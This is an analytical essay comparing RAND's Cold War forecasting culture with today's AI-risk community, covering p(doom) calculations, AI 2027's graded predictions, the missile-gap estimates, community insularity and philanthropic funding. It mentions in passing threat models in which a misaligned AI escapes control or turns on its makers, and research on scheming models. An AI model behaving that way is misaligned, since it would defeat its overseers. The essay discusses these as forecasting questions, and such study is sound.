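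Kahn and Wiener had already identified another limit. A stated probability, they wrote, conveys how confident someone is in a prediction, "but often not the confidence we feel in our confidence." A person might give 50 percent both to a coin landing heads and to a stranger winning a chess match. A conversation with a chess player could raise the chess estimate to 90 percent, but it would take an inspection of the coin to change the other. A p(doom) is like the chess estimate. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why* reports an estimate, built from eleven claims, that rose from 3.38 percent to 17.42 percent in a year. Some of the increase came from new views on the claims, but the more fundamental reason was that the author had decided a correction in the first calculation was completely wrong. The decimals come from multiplication, and an estimate that can change this much when the method is revised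 isn't accurate to two decimal places.

### Six steps and fifty years

Many people estimate p(doom) by breaking disaster into steps. Suppose AI kills everyone only if six things happen: somebody builds a powerful enough system, it is misaligned, it escapes control, and so on. The probability of disaster is then the product of the six probabilities, each given that the earlier steps have happened.

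| Chance of each step | Chance of all six |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12% |
| 0.8 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 53% |

Hardly anybody can tell a probability of 0.7 from one of 0.8 by introspection when the subject is a technology that doesn't exist yet. But if a forecast multiplies six such probabilities, using 0.8 instead of 0.7 for each more than doubles the estimated risk of disaster, from about 12% to 26%, and using 0.9 raises it to about 53%.

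This isn't a contrived example. In 2021 the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 into six steps, with probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent, and got about 5 percent. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five gives about 12 percent. (Carlsmith later raised his own estimate to more than 10 percent.)

The result also depends on the number of steps. Six steps at 0.8 each give 26 percent, while twelve give 7 percent. A person can therefore make almost any disaster look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps, unless the probability of each step rises as steps are added. The product also covers only one route to disaster. A second, independent route with the same 26 percent chance would raise the overall chance of disaster to about 46 percent.

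A small yearly risk can add up to a large one over decades. With a 1 percent risk of disaster each year, the chance of avoiding it for 50 years is 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61 percent, which leaves a 39 percent chance that it happens at some point. The 50-year risk is about 22 percent if the yearly risk is 0.5 percent, and 64 percent if it is 2 percent. These totals assume that the yearly risk stays the same and that nobody acts to reduce it.

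People made this kind of argument about nuclear war. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow declared it certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years, and in the sense he meant, none did. More than 77 years have now passed since the first Soviet test without a nuclear war. The chance of such a long peace would have been only about 2 percent if the risk had been 5 percent a year, but 46 percent if the risk had been 1 percent a year. The record therefore counts heavily against estimates of 5 percent or more, but it doesn't show whether the true figure is 1 percent or 0.1 percent. There is no comparable record for AI.

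### Recht and Lawson on false authority

In *The Doom Franchise*, published in November 2026, the Berkeley computer scientist Ben Recht accused AI forecasters of using numbers to make their fears look scientific. He wrote that computers give prophets of doom "illusory objectivity through charts, numbers, and simulations" (Recht, 2026). Their predecessors, in his account, are the population forecasters of the 1970s, not RAND. Paul Ehrlich had predicted famine from rough calculations, and *The Limits to Growth* then supported similar fears with a computer model.

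Recht's worry is mainly political. Drawing on the scholar Sheila Jasanoff, he argues that once experts have turned a dispute into a technical one, the people it affects lose their standing to take part. The argument fits some Cold War cases well. Krauthammer's missile count turned the question of who loses a nuclear war into one that only a specialist could answer. The argument fits p(doom) less well, because anyone can reply with their own number without equipment or training. *AI 2027* even announced prizes for the best rival scenarios. The argument applies better to the more elaborate computer models that now produce dates for human-level AI.

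Recht also argues that documents like *AI 2027* are "design documents, not forecasts," since they collect what engineers and executives plan to do, and companies with trillions of dollars then do it. He is partly right, but a forecast based on somebody's plans is still a forecast. It doesn't deserve much credit for foresight, but the people those plans would affect should still pay attention to it. His argument is weakest when applied to catastrophe, which matters most. The companies do plan to automate programming, but Recht also has to claim that they want a machine god that will kill people or keep them as pets, and he offers little evidence for that.

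Sean Lawson, who studies how people talk about cyber threats, published his criticism a month earlier. He objects to the stories, though critics of AI forecasts often combine this complaint with the one about numbers. He traces the stories back to RAND, whose war games in the 1950s aimed to be structured and scientific. In his account, exercises like these are useful fictions. A company imagines a catastrophe, journalists report that serious people are worried, and readers take the worry as a sign that the catastrophe is coming, though nobody has added any evidence. He points out that cyber specialists have simulated such disasters for thirty years, and that when the United States went to war with Iran, cyberattacks were the least effective part of Iran's response.

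Curi writes that many insiders expect a major event within six to twelve months, and a reader may well take the companies' planning exercises as confirmation. OpenAI's spokesperson told her that its scenarios "are not treated as inevitable." Lawson agrees that planning for bad outcomes is worthwhile but objects to what people infer from the plans. Unlike a scenario, the insiders' expectation has a deadline, so it will be clear by October 2027 whether they were right.

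### Why use numbers at all?

Kahn and Wiener answered the charge of false precision before it was made against AI forecasters. They used numbers "to improve precision in communication, not because the variable can be precisely measured," and thought numbers were often more useful than words like "small" or "unlikely."

In 1951, CIA analysts wrote that there was a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimate, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent. They had not realized that they disagreed about whether an attack was likely, and they would have found out quickly if they had used numbers.

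The reply works only if listeners know that the number describes someone's belief. Kahn and Wiener explained this at length in a book, but headlines usually give a p(doom) without explanation.

AI forecasters also point out that numbers can be scored. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the gap between the stated probability and what happened, with 1 for "it happened" and 0 for "it didn't," so lower is better. Suppose one event out of ten comes about. Forecasters who gave each of the ten the same probability would get these averages:

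| Stated probability | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.250 |
| 10% | 0.090 |
| 1% | 0.098 |

The forecaster who said 10 percent does best, as expected, but she barely beats the one who said 1 percent, and it would take far more than ten questions to tell them apart reliably. Much of the disagreement over p(doom) is also between people at 1 percent and people at 10 percent. Scoring is even less able to settle it, because p(doom) concerns a single event and nobody would be left to score the forecasts if it happened.

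People can at least score forecasts of the AI progress that would precede a disaster. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines a survey that asked for predictions about AI during 2025. Respondents were somewhat too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability. They expected the best score to reach 88 percent by the end of the year, and it reached 81. They were much too pessimistic about the leading AI companies' combined revenue, predicting only about half the actual total. Nobody could have measured these errors if the respondents had predicted only "rapid progress."

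### How Kahn's forecasts turned out

Muehlhauser's evaluation of *The Year 2000* links the two groups. He had run the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, and in 2016 he was at Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. He was trying to find out how reliable long-range forecasts are, and he looked to Kahn's forecasts for a track record.

Kahn and Wiener's book lists 100 technical innovations they thought "very likely" by the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright had eight experts rate each forecast on a five-point scale: "Bingo," "Okay," "Not Yet," "Oops" and "What?" About 45 of the 100 averaged "Okay" or better, which counted as accurate.

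The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication, the spread of business computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes. The four worst-rated were long-term human hibernation, short-term human hibernation, the use of nuclear explosives for jobs like mining, and cheap, reasonably effective defense against ballistic missiles. Two of the four were about nuclear or missile technology, which Kahn knew better than almost anyone.

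The 45 percent figure is hard to judge on its own, because nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same list, and some entries were so vague that the judges disagreed about what they meant. It does look bad next to the authors' stated confidence, since they wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of the estimates. Muehlhauser considers a kinder reading, that they only meant each item had a good chance, but doubts it because of a second list of 25 "less likely" innovations. The authors called these even-money bets "give or take a factor of five." Odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1 correspond to probabilities between 17 and 83 percent. If those were the less likely innovations, the authors must have given each item on the first list more than an 83 percent chance.

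If that's right, Kahn and Wiener expected at least 83 successes and got about 45. Untrained people do better than this on quiz questions, where they tend to be right 70 to 80 percent of the time when they say they are 90 percent sure. Kahn was badly overconfident even though he had a sophisticated theory of what probabilities mean.

### How *AI 2027* is doing

The AI Futures Project has graded its own predictions in *AI 2027*, which Kahn never did for the list in *The Year 2000*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the pace of real events with the scenario's for each measurable prediction, and puts progress at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's annual revenue had reached about $20 billion, slightly ahead of the predicted $18 billion. The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5 percent, below the predicted 85 percent.

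The scenario came out in April 2025 and has AI research taking off 21 months later, in January 2027. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, reaching that point would take 32 months, until about the end of 2027.

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace at 70 to 90 percent. Progress may have sped up, but they had also removed some older predictions from the comparison, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, so this figure isn't quite comparable with the earlier one. The result also depends on how the predictions are averaged. In February, averaging over individual predictions would have given 75 percent, because nearly half of them were about computing power and those were mostly on pace.

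They acknowledged the misses. The story's mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up," describes Beijing merging its AI companies' research into one national effort, which does not seem to have happened. The story's leading company has better security than the real ones. Their biggest error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI, at least as measured by the survey they had chosen. These misses lend Recht some support, since the story did well on revenue and computing power, where it could follow the companies' plans, and badly on the Chinese government and the public, where it had no such plans to follow. The slow progress on benchmarks doesn't fit that pattern, though.

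Critics have graded the scenario less generously. In *The Reverent in the Right*, Recht (2026) calls its concrete predictions a decidedly mixed bag, saying that many had already come true when they were written and that others failed, such as a 30 percent rise in the stock market during 2026. The AI Futures Project concedes part of this, remarking that a passage about companies writing down rules for their models' behavior was already true at publication and "an easy one." FutureSearch, a forecasting company, was more favorable. Its staff had studied the project's models in 2025 and expected slower progress, but a year later the company wrote that many predictions in a story they had found farfetched were now "scarily close" to reality.

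That is a better start than Kahn and Wiener's list, but the two records are hard to compare because Kahn and Wiener were looking 33 years ahead, while most of the graded predictions in *AI 2027* looked no more than 18 months ahead. A success rate near Kahn's is not unusual for short-range predictions. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts, most of them for the following twelve months, and counts 48 percent as full hits.

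The predictions graded so far come from the part of *AI 2027* that its authors trusted most, the forecast through 2026. They wrote that this part was much better grounded than the rest because it mostly extended existing trends, and that events in 2027 could plausibly go five times slower or faster than they described. The disaster comes after 2026. A good score so far is a reason to take the authors seriously about how quickly AI will improve, but none of the graded predictions tests whether such an advanced AI would turn on its makers.

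## Closed expert communities in Santa Monica and the Bay Area

People who estimate the chance of something that has never happened can rarely check their estimates against events, so they depend heavily on the people they argue with to correct them. Agreement among ten experts is decent evidence for a conclusion if they reached it separately, but weaker evidence if they trained together, eat lunch together and read the same reports, because they may all have made the same mistake. Critics suspect RAND in the 1950s and AI safety researchers in the San Francisco Bay Area of this problem, which they usually call insularity.

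The word covers at least six things, and a group can have some of them without the others:

| Mark of insularity | RAND in the late 1950s | AI safety in the Bay Area |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits with similar backgrounds | Strong | Strong, but weakening |
| Shared social life | Strong | Strong |
| Private vocabulary | Strong | Strong |
| Prestige that only insiders can award | Mixed, since the Air Force also judged the work | Strong on the forums |
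| Secrecy | Strong | Weak on the forums, strong inside companies |
| Little exposure to outside criticism | Strong for secret studies, weak for books | Mixed |

These scores are rough judgments. The RAND scores are based largely on one man's memoir, and the Bay Area scores on journalism, interviews and one academic study.

### Life at RAND

Daniel Ellsberg, a young economist from Harvard, spent the summer of 1958 at RAND and joined the permanent staff the next year. (He became famous in 1971 for leaking the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.) His memoir, *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), describes colleagues who came and went at all hours and talked only about work at lunch. He worked seventy-hour weeks that first summer, mostly reading secret studies. Nearly everyone was working on how to deter a Soviet surprise attack, and they believed they understood the danger better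 than the generals, Congress or the president did.

The RAND analysts also thought nuclear war was close. Ellsberg and another young analyst, Alain Enthoven, turned down a generous retirement plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect. When Ellsberg's old faculty adviser accused him of selling out for a high salary, Ellsberg answered that he would gladly do the work without pay.

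People at RAND spoke to each other without deference. At one of his first meetings, Ellsberg was there to take notes but offered an opinion, and Herman Kahn told him, "You're absolutely wrong." Ellsberg was delighted, because his undergraduate friends had talked to each other like that, and he felt he had found a home.

At dinner parties, two or three men from RAND would gather in a corner to murmur about classified work, because their wives had no security clearances. After the meal, the women went to another room so the men could talk. Ellsberg remembered only a few professional women at RAND who had clearances.

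He wrote this nearly sixty years later, after turning against the work, so he had some reason to remember RAND's staff as spellbound. They agreed with each other less than he suggests. The mathematicians and social scientists built rival war games because they disagreed about how to study a crisis, and Albert Wohlstetter wanted Kahn to burn his manuscript.

### Friends, housemates and forums

Berkeley and San Francisco are 13 miles apart, and much of the AI safety field lives in one or the other. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that a safety researcher there will almost certainly have close friends, co-workers and lovers in the same office or at a leading AI company. The ties reach the top of the field. Holden Karnofsky, who helped direct billions of dollars in charitable grants, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Palladium describes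 her brother Dario, who runs the company, as Karnofsky's roommate at the time they founded it. (Transformer is hardly a hostile outsider. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which also pays for much of the field.)

Personal connections also help people get hired. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his team, told Transformer that it is "just so much easier" to take someone he already knows than to check out a stranger from the internet.

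Much of the field's research appears first on LessWrong and its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. To join the Alignment Forum, a writer has to win the trust of existing members, and the moderators say working on alignment professionally isn't enough. In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor who works on safety, listed the reasons researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places. They said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and that they were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, complains that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compares to three years in other fields.

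Outsiders see problems with this insularity. Some academics who study language models complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network, keep rediscovering existing methods. Transformer also quotes researchers who compare work on scheming AI with the ape-language studies of fifty years ago, when scientists who badly wanted apes to talk read too much into their gestures. The researchers worry that a small set of overlapping authors, all expecting dangerous AI soon, will similarly over-interpret what models do.

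If alignment researchers worked in a closed community, you'd expect few outside checks on their results. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an outside team's attack on its central claim. With so small a sample, the true share of papers citing such checks could be as high as 28 percent, and one person did all the coding. Nine of the ten papers did discuss their own limitations seriously. Navaie also thinks independent checks are too rare in mainstream AI research, so their absence may have more to do with computer science in general than with a closed community in Berkeley.

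### Ahmed's study of the field

Shazeda Ahmed, a scholar of technology and society, led the main academic study of this milieu with four Princeton colleagues, Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang (Princeton CITP). As a graduate student at Berkeley, Ahmed had kept meeting a close-knit group of people at the edges of AI events. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried began giving large sums to their causes, and Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that she wanted to see what effect the money would have.

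The resulting paper, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, came out in 2024. An epistemic culture is the set of habits by which a group of experts produces and accepts knowledge. Ahmed and her colleagues looked for these habits in four places:

- web forums and career advice,
- forecasts of AI progress,
- research papers on AI safety,
- prize competitions.

They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and AI safety had merged into a single community, and that its recruiting and research reinforce each other. They illustrated this with an imaginary computer science student. She joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, debates on the forums and takes a job building language models at a tech company, where she keeps up with research posted on the forums. By then she has chosen her friends, career and reading from the same community,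 and her views are starting to reach journalists and politicians.

On Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that recruits had mostly studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, with some from philosophy and physics, and that they shared a small canon of books. RAND's early staff came from much the same fields. Some outsiders came for the money, such as professors who took a grant to get out of teaching for a semester and didn't ask what its donors believed. Others wore effective altruism merchandise and told her they didn't agree with all the ideas but really liked the community.

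The study describes one community in depth and deliberately leaves out parallel ones, so it can't show that AI safety is more insular than other fields. Academics also marry each other and give each other prizes, and the study's own publication shows similar insularity. It appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*, and the editors told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's work in a "supportive" process because reviewers elsewhere had objected to how they wrote about power. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but it resembles what the AI safety researchers did when they built their own forum.

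Ahmed's finding about influence also suggests that the group is not entirely closed. She and her colleagues found members across technology companies, universities and policy organizations, where they presumably meet many people who disagree with them. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she estimated that about a fifth of the people on *Time* magazine's recent lists of the most influential people in AI came from AI safety. She worries that readers will take their views for the whole field's consensus.

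### Whether the field has opened up

The study describes AI safety around 2022 and 2023, and the field has grown a great deal since then. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Safety research rose from 0.5 percent of the papers (about 35) in 2020 to 6.4 percent (about 1,300) in 2025. These papers are peer-reviewed, so safety researchers are no longer only talking to each other on a forum.

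Silva still calls the community insular. Only 11 percent of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of AI ethics papers, and only 8 of 2,182 safety papers mention race. These figures show that safety researchers have kept to a narrow range of subjects, which is a separate criticism from having a narrow social circle.

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. They say that, in response to critics such as Ahmed, AI safety expanded to include governance and the safety of whole systems. But they found that technical researchers collaborate across disciplines less than others do and value research on human subjects less. They recruited mainly through one international conference, and about 71 percent of their respondents work in universities, so the survey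 is probably weak evidence about the group houses and nonprofits of Berkeley.

*A genealogy of AI safety* reports that government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, as half a dozen national institutes took up the subject. Recruitment and funding are now more varied than when Ahmed started. None of the 2026 papers measures whether the Bay Area's social circle has become more open, but Transformer's reporting suggests it hasn't.

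### Belfield's comparison

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, who worked on existential risk at Cambridge, presented passages about life at RAND from Ellsberg's memoir and asked people in effective altruism and AI risk whether any of them sounded familiar. He found the sense of urgency, secret insight and mission "strikingly similar" to that in his own circle. He also recognized the constant shop talk, blunt arguments, high starting salaries and shortage of women, and had heard people in his circle say that they weren't paying into a pension or would work for free. This is one of the few explicit comparisons of the two groups, and Belfield is sympathetic to the AI side.

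Belfield was afraid of one mistake in particular. He imagined that well-meaning AI experts might become convinced that a rival was about to build human-level AI first. They might then campaign for a crash program, at perhaps 0.4 percent of American GDP (about $84 billion a year), only to learn that the rival had never been racing. He drew three lessons:

1. Make sure that there really is a race, for example by tracking where top researchers and computing power are going.
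2. Be careful with secrecy, which can hide contrary evidence and also flatters the people who are let in.
3. Remember that governments need experts for such a program, so experts shouldn't give up their power easily.

He told his readers that they were not smarter than Kahn, Wohlstetter or John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped invent game theory, and that those men had been wrong.

Most of the resemblances Belfield lists aren't specific to RAND. He says that many also hold for the Manhattan Project, and long hours, a sense of mission and blunt argument are common in start-ups too. His historical cases are also selective. Besides the missile gap, he describes a "bomber gap" in the mid-1950s, when American intelligence expected hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers and the Soviets had about 30 of their new M-4s. But he acknowledges mistakes in the other direction, such as the American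 belief that the Soviets would need a decade to build an atomic bomb. His examples show that clever people can be wrong about a race, but not how often this happens or that the atmosphere at RAND contributed to it.

### What analysts believed about Soviet missiles

The missile gap is the best test because analysts gave numbers that could later be checked against satellite images. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States, and in October it launched Sputnik. Many Americans came to believe the Soviets were far ahead and would soon have enough missiles to destroy American bombers on the ground, the danger Wohlstetter had been describing for years.

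Ellsberg says that he and his colleagues accepted this lead as fact. Secret estimates led them to expect several hundred Soviet ICBMs, almost certainly by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. They concluded that a country building missiles that fast was preparing to blackmail or attack the United States, much as Hitler would have done.

The official figures for mid-1961 changed like this:

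| When the analysts made the estimate | Soviet ICBMs on launchers in mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 |
| August 1960 | 50 (Army and Navy), 150 (CIA), 200 (Air Force) |
| June 1961 | 50–100 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (most agencies), about 50 (Air Force) |

The February figures come from a declassified account released by the Department of Defense, and the August figures come from a CIA memorandum of the following May, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The June figure appears in Cabell's *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 61* (1961), in which the CIA's acting director told the White House that it was "probably too high." The State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reproduces the September estimate.

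Censors have removed most of the September estimate's description of its evidence, but much of that evidence came from Corona, the first American spy satellite program. Day writes in *Of myths and missiles* that Corona's first success, in August 1960, reduced the uncertainty, and that a mission in late 1961 finally proved that Siberia was not full of hidden missiles.

Ellsberg remembered the new estimate as "exactly four" Soviet ICBMs, at a site called Plesetsk, against about forty American ones. Belfield repeats this and dates the discovery to the estimate of June 7, 1961. That date is wrong, because in June the agencies still estimated 50 to 100. In September they estimated 10 to 25, though they allowed that the true number might be only a few. The September range still put the United States ahead, but by between 1.6 and 4 to one, not ten to one. Four does seem to be the right number for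 Plesetsk, and Weapons and Warfare gives it too.

The analysts had been wrong about the Soviet program rather than about Soviet ambition in general. By September 1961 they believed that, in about 1958, Soviet leaders had decided to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles while developing better ones. The agencies still expected 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. Ellsberg thought the news "virtually" demolished the premise that the Soviets wanted world conquest. It was certainly strong evidence that they weren't planning a surprise missile attack in 1961, but weaker evidence of what they wanted later. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that American estimates in the 1960s generally put future Soviet forces too low.

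### Insularity or Air Force interest?

Budget interests, rather than a closed community, could explain the high estimates of Soviet missiles. The Air Force stood to get most of the new American missiles, and it always gave the highest Soviet numbers. The State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, the estimate of August 1960, comes close to a natural experiment because all the agencies had the same evidence and chose among three hypothetical Soviet programs. The Air Force chose one that would reach 700 launchers by mid-1963, the head of the CIA chose 400, and the Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, chose 200. When the September 1961 estimate cut the figures, the Air Force dissented again. Politicians could choose among the competing numbers, and the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* quotes the judgment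 that Kennedy chose the Air Force's over others he had received.

Institutional self-interest can't fully explain the estimates, though. Neither the CIA nor the State Department had missiles to buy, yet the CIA's estimate for mid-1961 was three times the Army and Navy's, and the State Department's intelligence chief thought the Soviet program through 1961 was closer to the Air Force's estimate than to the CIA's. Even the Army and Navy, which stood to benefit from a low number, expected 50 Soviet missiles when there were about four.

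The agencies all reasoned from what Soviet leaders would probably want and could probably build, because they judged that they had too little direct evidence to go on. They had found no operational launch site apart from the test range at Tyuratam. The CIA (1961) admitted in an annex to the June estimate that indirect evidence and ideas about Soviet thinking played a much larger part in counting missiles than in counting bombers. The Army's intelligence chief had objected in 1960 that the failure to find missiles was itself evidence, and that ignoring it would lead to overestimates.

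He was right, but only to an extent that depended on how much of the likely territory analysts had searched. Suppose the Soviets had 150 launchers in groups of eight, or about nineteen sites, scattered at random over the likely areas. Analysts who had searched 5 percent of those areas would miss every site about 38 percent of the time, so finding none would be weak evidence against such a force. If they had searched 20 percent, they would miss every site only about 1.4 percent of the time. By September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of more than half of the likeliest territory, which made a large hidden force very implausible.

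RAND's insularity explains less than Belfield's comparison might suggest. Its analysts got the idea of a missile gap from the intelligence agencies and from the Air Force, which paid them, and many people outside RAND believed it too. But insularity does help to explain why clever analysts who enjoyed proving each other wrong didn't take the lower estimates more seriously. Ellsberg blames secrecy in particular. He wrote that "my clearances had been my undoing" because access to secret estimates made him and his colleagues feel that they knew the truth.

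One small piece of evidence suggests that mixed membership helps. In February 1960, a group with members from the Army, Navy, Air Force, CIA and National Security Agency began looking for Soviet launch sites. In April, more than a year before the official figures fell sharply, the group reported that Tyuratam was the only operational one.

### Seeing a danger early

Defenders of the AI safety community reply that small, intense groups sometimes notice what everyone else has missed. Krueger recalls that until recently most academics dismissed worries about alignment as "very fringe." Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compares their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion, but she now calls the subject "super, super hot." Applications to MATS, a training program for safety researchers, have risen about twentyfold in three years. *The AI people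 have been right a lot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also defends the community's record. A skeptical commenter there answers that *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had already made everyone familiar with dangerous AI.

The commenter has a point about the idea, but films didn't found research programs or train people to work on the problem. It is harder to decide how much being early should count, because a group can deserve credit for noticing a danger and still be a poor guide to its size or date. Wohlstetter's team at RAND correctly saw, before the Air Force did, that a surprise attack could destroy bombers on their bases. His successors then badly misjudged how many missiles the Soviets had for such an attack.

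AI safety researchers also disagree with each other, sharply and in public. McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, interviewed 17 experts and found more opposition than expected to standard views, such as the belief that a takeover by misaligned AI is the main threat. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it partly to the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. But disagreement protects a group from a shared mistake only if someone questions the assumption behind it. RAND's analysts argued about almost everything, but Ellsberg doesn't describe any of them questioning whether there was a missile gap. McLean's interviews are reassuring because some of the dissent was about the basic threat. The sample was small, though, and people who think the whole subject is a mistake mostly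 don't become AI safety experts.

### Public arguments and private evidence

The best reply to this comparison is that almost everything AI risk strategists believe is on the internet, whereas Ellsberg's colleagues couldn't discuss their work with their wives. Anyone can read LessWrong, and hostile critics read it at length. An outsider who finds a flaw in the argument can publish a criticism the same day.

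However, RAND's arguments were public too. Wohlstetter published his case for the vulnerability of American bombers, and Kahn published more than 600 pages. The number of Soviet missiles was secret, so readers could check the reasoning but not the number it depended on. AI risk has a similar problem when the important evidence concerns systems and experiments that companies keep private.

Transformer reports that companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their control over what staff could publish from around 2022. One former OpenAI employee described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who combed through papers and blog posts, mostly worrying about how they would look. He said this affected which projects people were willing to start, since nobody wants to spend months on something the company may not let them publish. A former OpenAI researcher also said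 claims about how good AI would be were much easier to get approved than claims about its downsides.

This evidence is thin because it comes from anonymous sources at one company. If it is typical, the secrecy would tend to make AI look safer than it is, whereas the Air Force's secrets made the Soviets look stronger than they were. But Transformer also accuses AI companies of advertising catastrophic risks to present themselves as the responsible people who should build the technology first. The Air Force's bias ran in one direction, so readers who knew about it could lower its estimates, but outsiders can't be sure whether what AI companies publish overstates or understates the danger.

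## Foundations, think tanks and access to government

Officials who can't see what AI companies keep private often turn to think tanks such as RAND for advice. The Air Force funded RAND in the 1950s, and since 2023 donors worried about AI catastrophe have given it tens of millions of dollars. Critics say these donors have gained an unelected role in American policymaking.

### Air Force contracts and a Ford loan

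RAND's first report, in May 1946, was about the design and uses of artificial satellites, according to INFORMS. The Army Air Forces, which became the Air Force the next year, paid for it through Douglas Aircraft. This was awkward because Douglas also sold them planes. In February 1948 the Air Force's Chief of Staff approved making RAND a separate nonprofit. That freed RAND from a manufacturer with an interest in its conclusions, but the Air Force was still its only client.

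H. Rowan Gaither, a San Francisco lawyer, chaired the new RAND Corporation's board and helped arrange its loan from the Ford Foundation. The foundation then put him in charge of planning its own expansion. In 1952 it enlarged the loan so that RAND could do a wider range of research, according to Philanthropy Roundtable. Gaither became the foundation's president in 1953 while still chairing RAND's board.

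Gaither also had access to the White House. Weapons and Warfare describes the secret panel on the nation's defenses that President Eisenhower chose him to chair in 1957. The panel shared Wohlstetter's worry about a surprise attack and recommended spending about $25 billion on fallout shelters. Despite Gaither's access, Eisenhower didn't build them.

### RAND's analysts in office

RAND analysts had more influence once they held government jobs. In 1961 Robert McNamara made Charles Hitch, who had run RAND's economics division, comptroller of the Defense Department. Alain Enthoven, a young RAND analyst, later headed the department's systems analysis office. Wohlstetter's co-author Henry Rowen became a deputy assistant secretary.

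They brought program budgeting with them, which RAND traces to a budget its researchers produced for the Air Force in 1952. An ordinary military budget listed each service's spending on things like salaries, fuel and construction, whereas a program budget grouped spending by purpose over several years. Officials could therefore compare the cost of destroying the same targets with an Air Force bomber or a Navy missile submarine.

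The Air Force often lost these comparisons. McNamara cut its B-70 bomber program to a couple of prototypes and canceled Skybolt, a missile that would have kept its older bombers useful longer. In 1963 General Thomas White, a former Air Force Chief of Staff, complained about the "tree-full-of-owls type" of defense intellectual who had arrived in Washington.

So Air Force money hadn't simply bought these men's loyalty, though a cynic could say they were now serving a secretary who wanted to control costs. Their work while the Air Force was still paying them is better evidence. Wohlstetter's team told the Air Force that its bases were in the wrong places, and the early bomber study recommended planes that Air Force pilots hated. RAND's staff were willing to criticize the Air Force's methods, but they seldom asked whether the country needed a large bomber force.

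In July 1961 Kahn founded the Hudson Institute in Croton-on-Hudson, New York, with Max Singer, a lawyer who had worked with him at RAND, and Oscar Ruebhausen, an adviser to Governor Nelson Rockefeller. Its first large contract came from the Pentagon's Office of Civil Defense, which had a lot to gain if the government accepted Kahn's views on shelters. In 1968 government auditors found that one of Hudson's civil defense studies had added "nothing to the state of the art" and that another was a "rehash of old, if not tired ideas."

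When government grants became harder to win in the 1970s, Hudson turned to companies such as IBM and Mobil. Kahn was by then arguing against predictions of worldwide shortages, which an oil company could only welcome. But he had already been optimistic about technology in *The Year 2000*, before Hudson needed the companies' money. They had no need to change his mind, because they could pay for the opinions he already had. (Hudson is now a conservative think tank in Washington, with revenue of $67 million in 2025.)

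### The AI safety grants

Open Philanthropy is the nearest thing in AI policy to the Ford Foundation. It gives away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In November 2025 it became Coefficient Giving, a name meant to signal its growing work with other donors, according to its staff in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

The most relevant institutions it supports are the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University; the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for technology fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks; and RAND.

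| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | CSET | $55 million | Launch |
| 2021 | CSET | $42 million | Further support |
| 2022 | Horizon | $2.9 million | First fellows |
| 2023 | Horizon | $11.8 million | Further support |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | AI policy training and research |
| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Biosecurity |
| October 2023 | RAND | $10.5 million | Emerging technology |
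| April 2024 | RAND | $2.5 million | AI policy training and research |
| After July 2024 | RAND | $6 million | Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | RAND | $2.5 million | Several programs |
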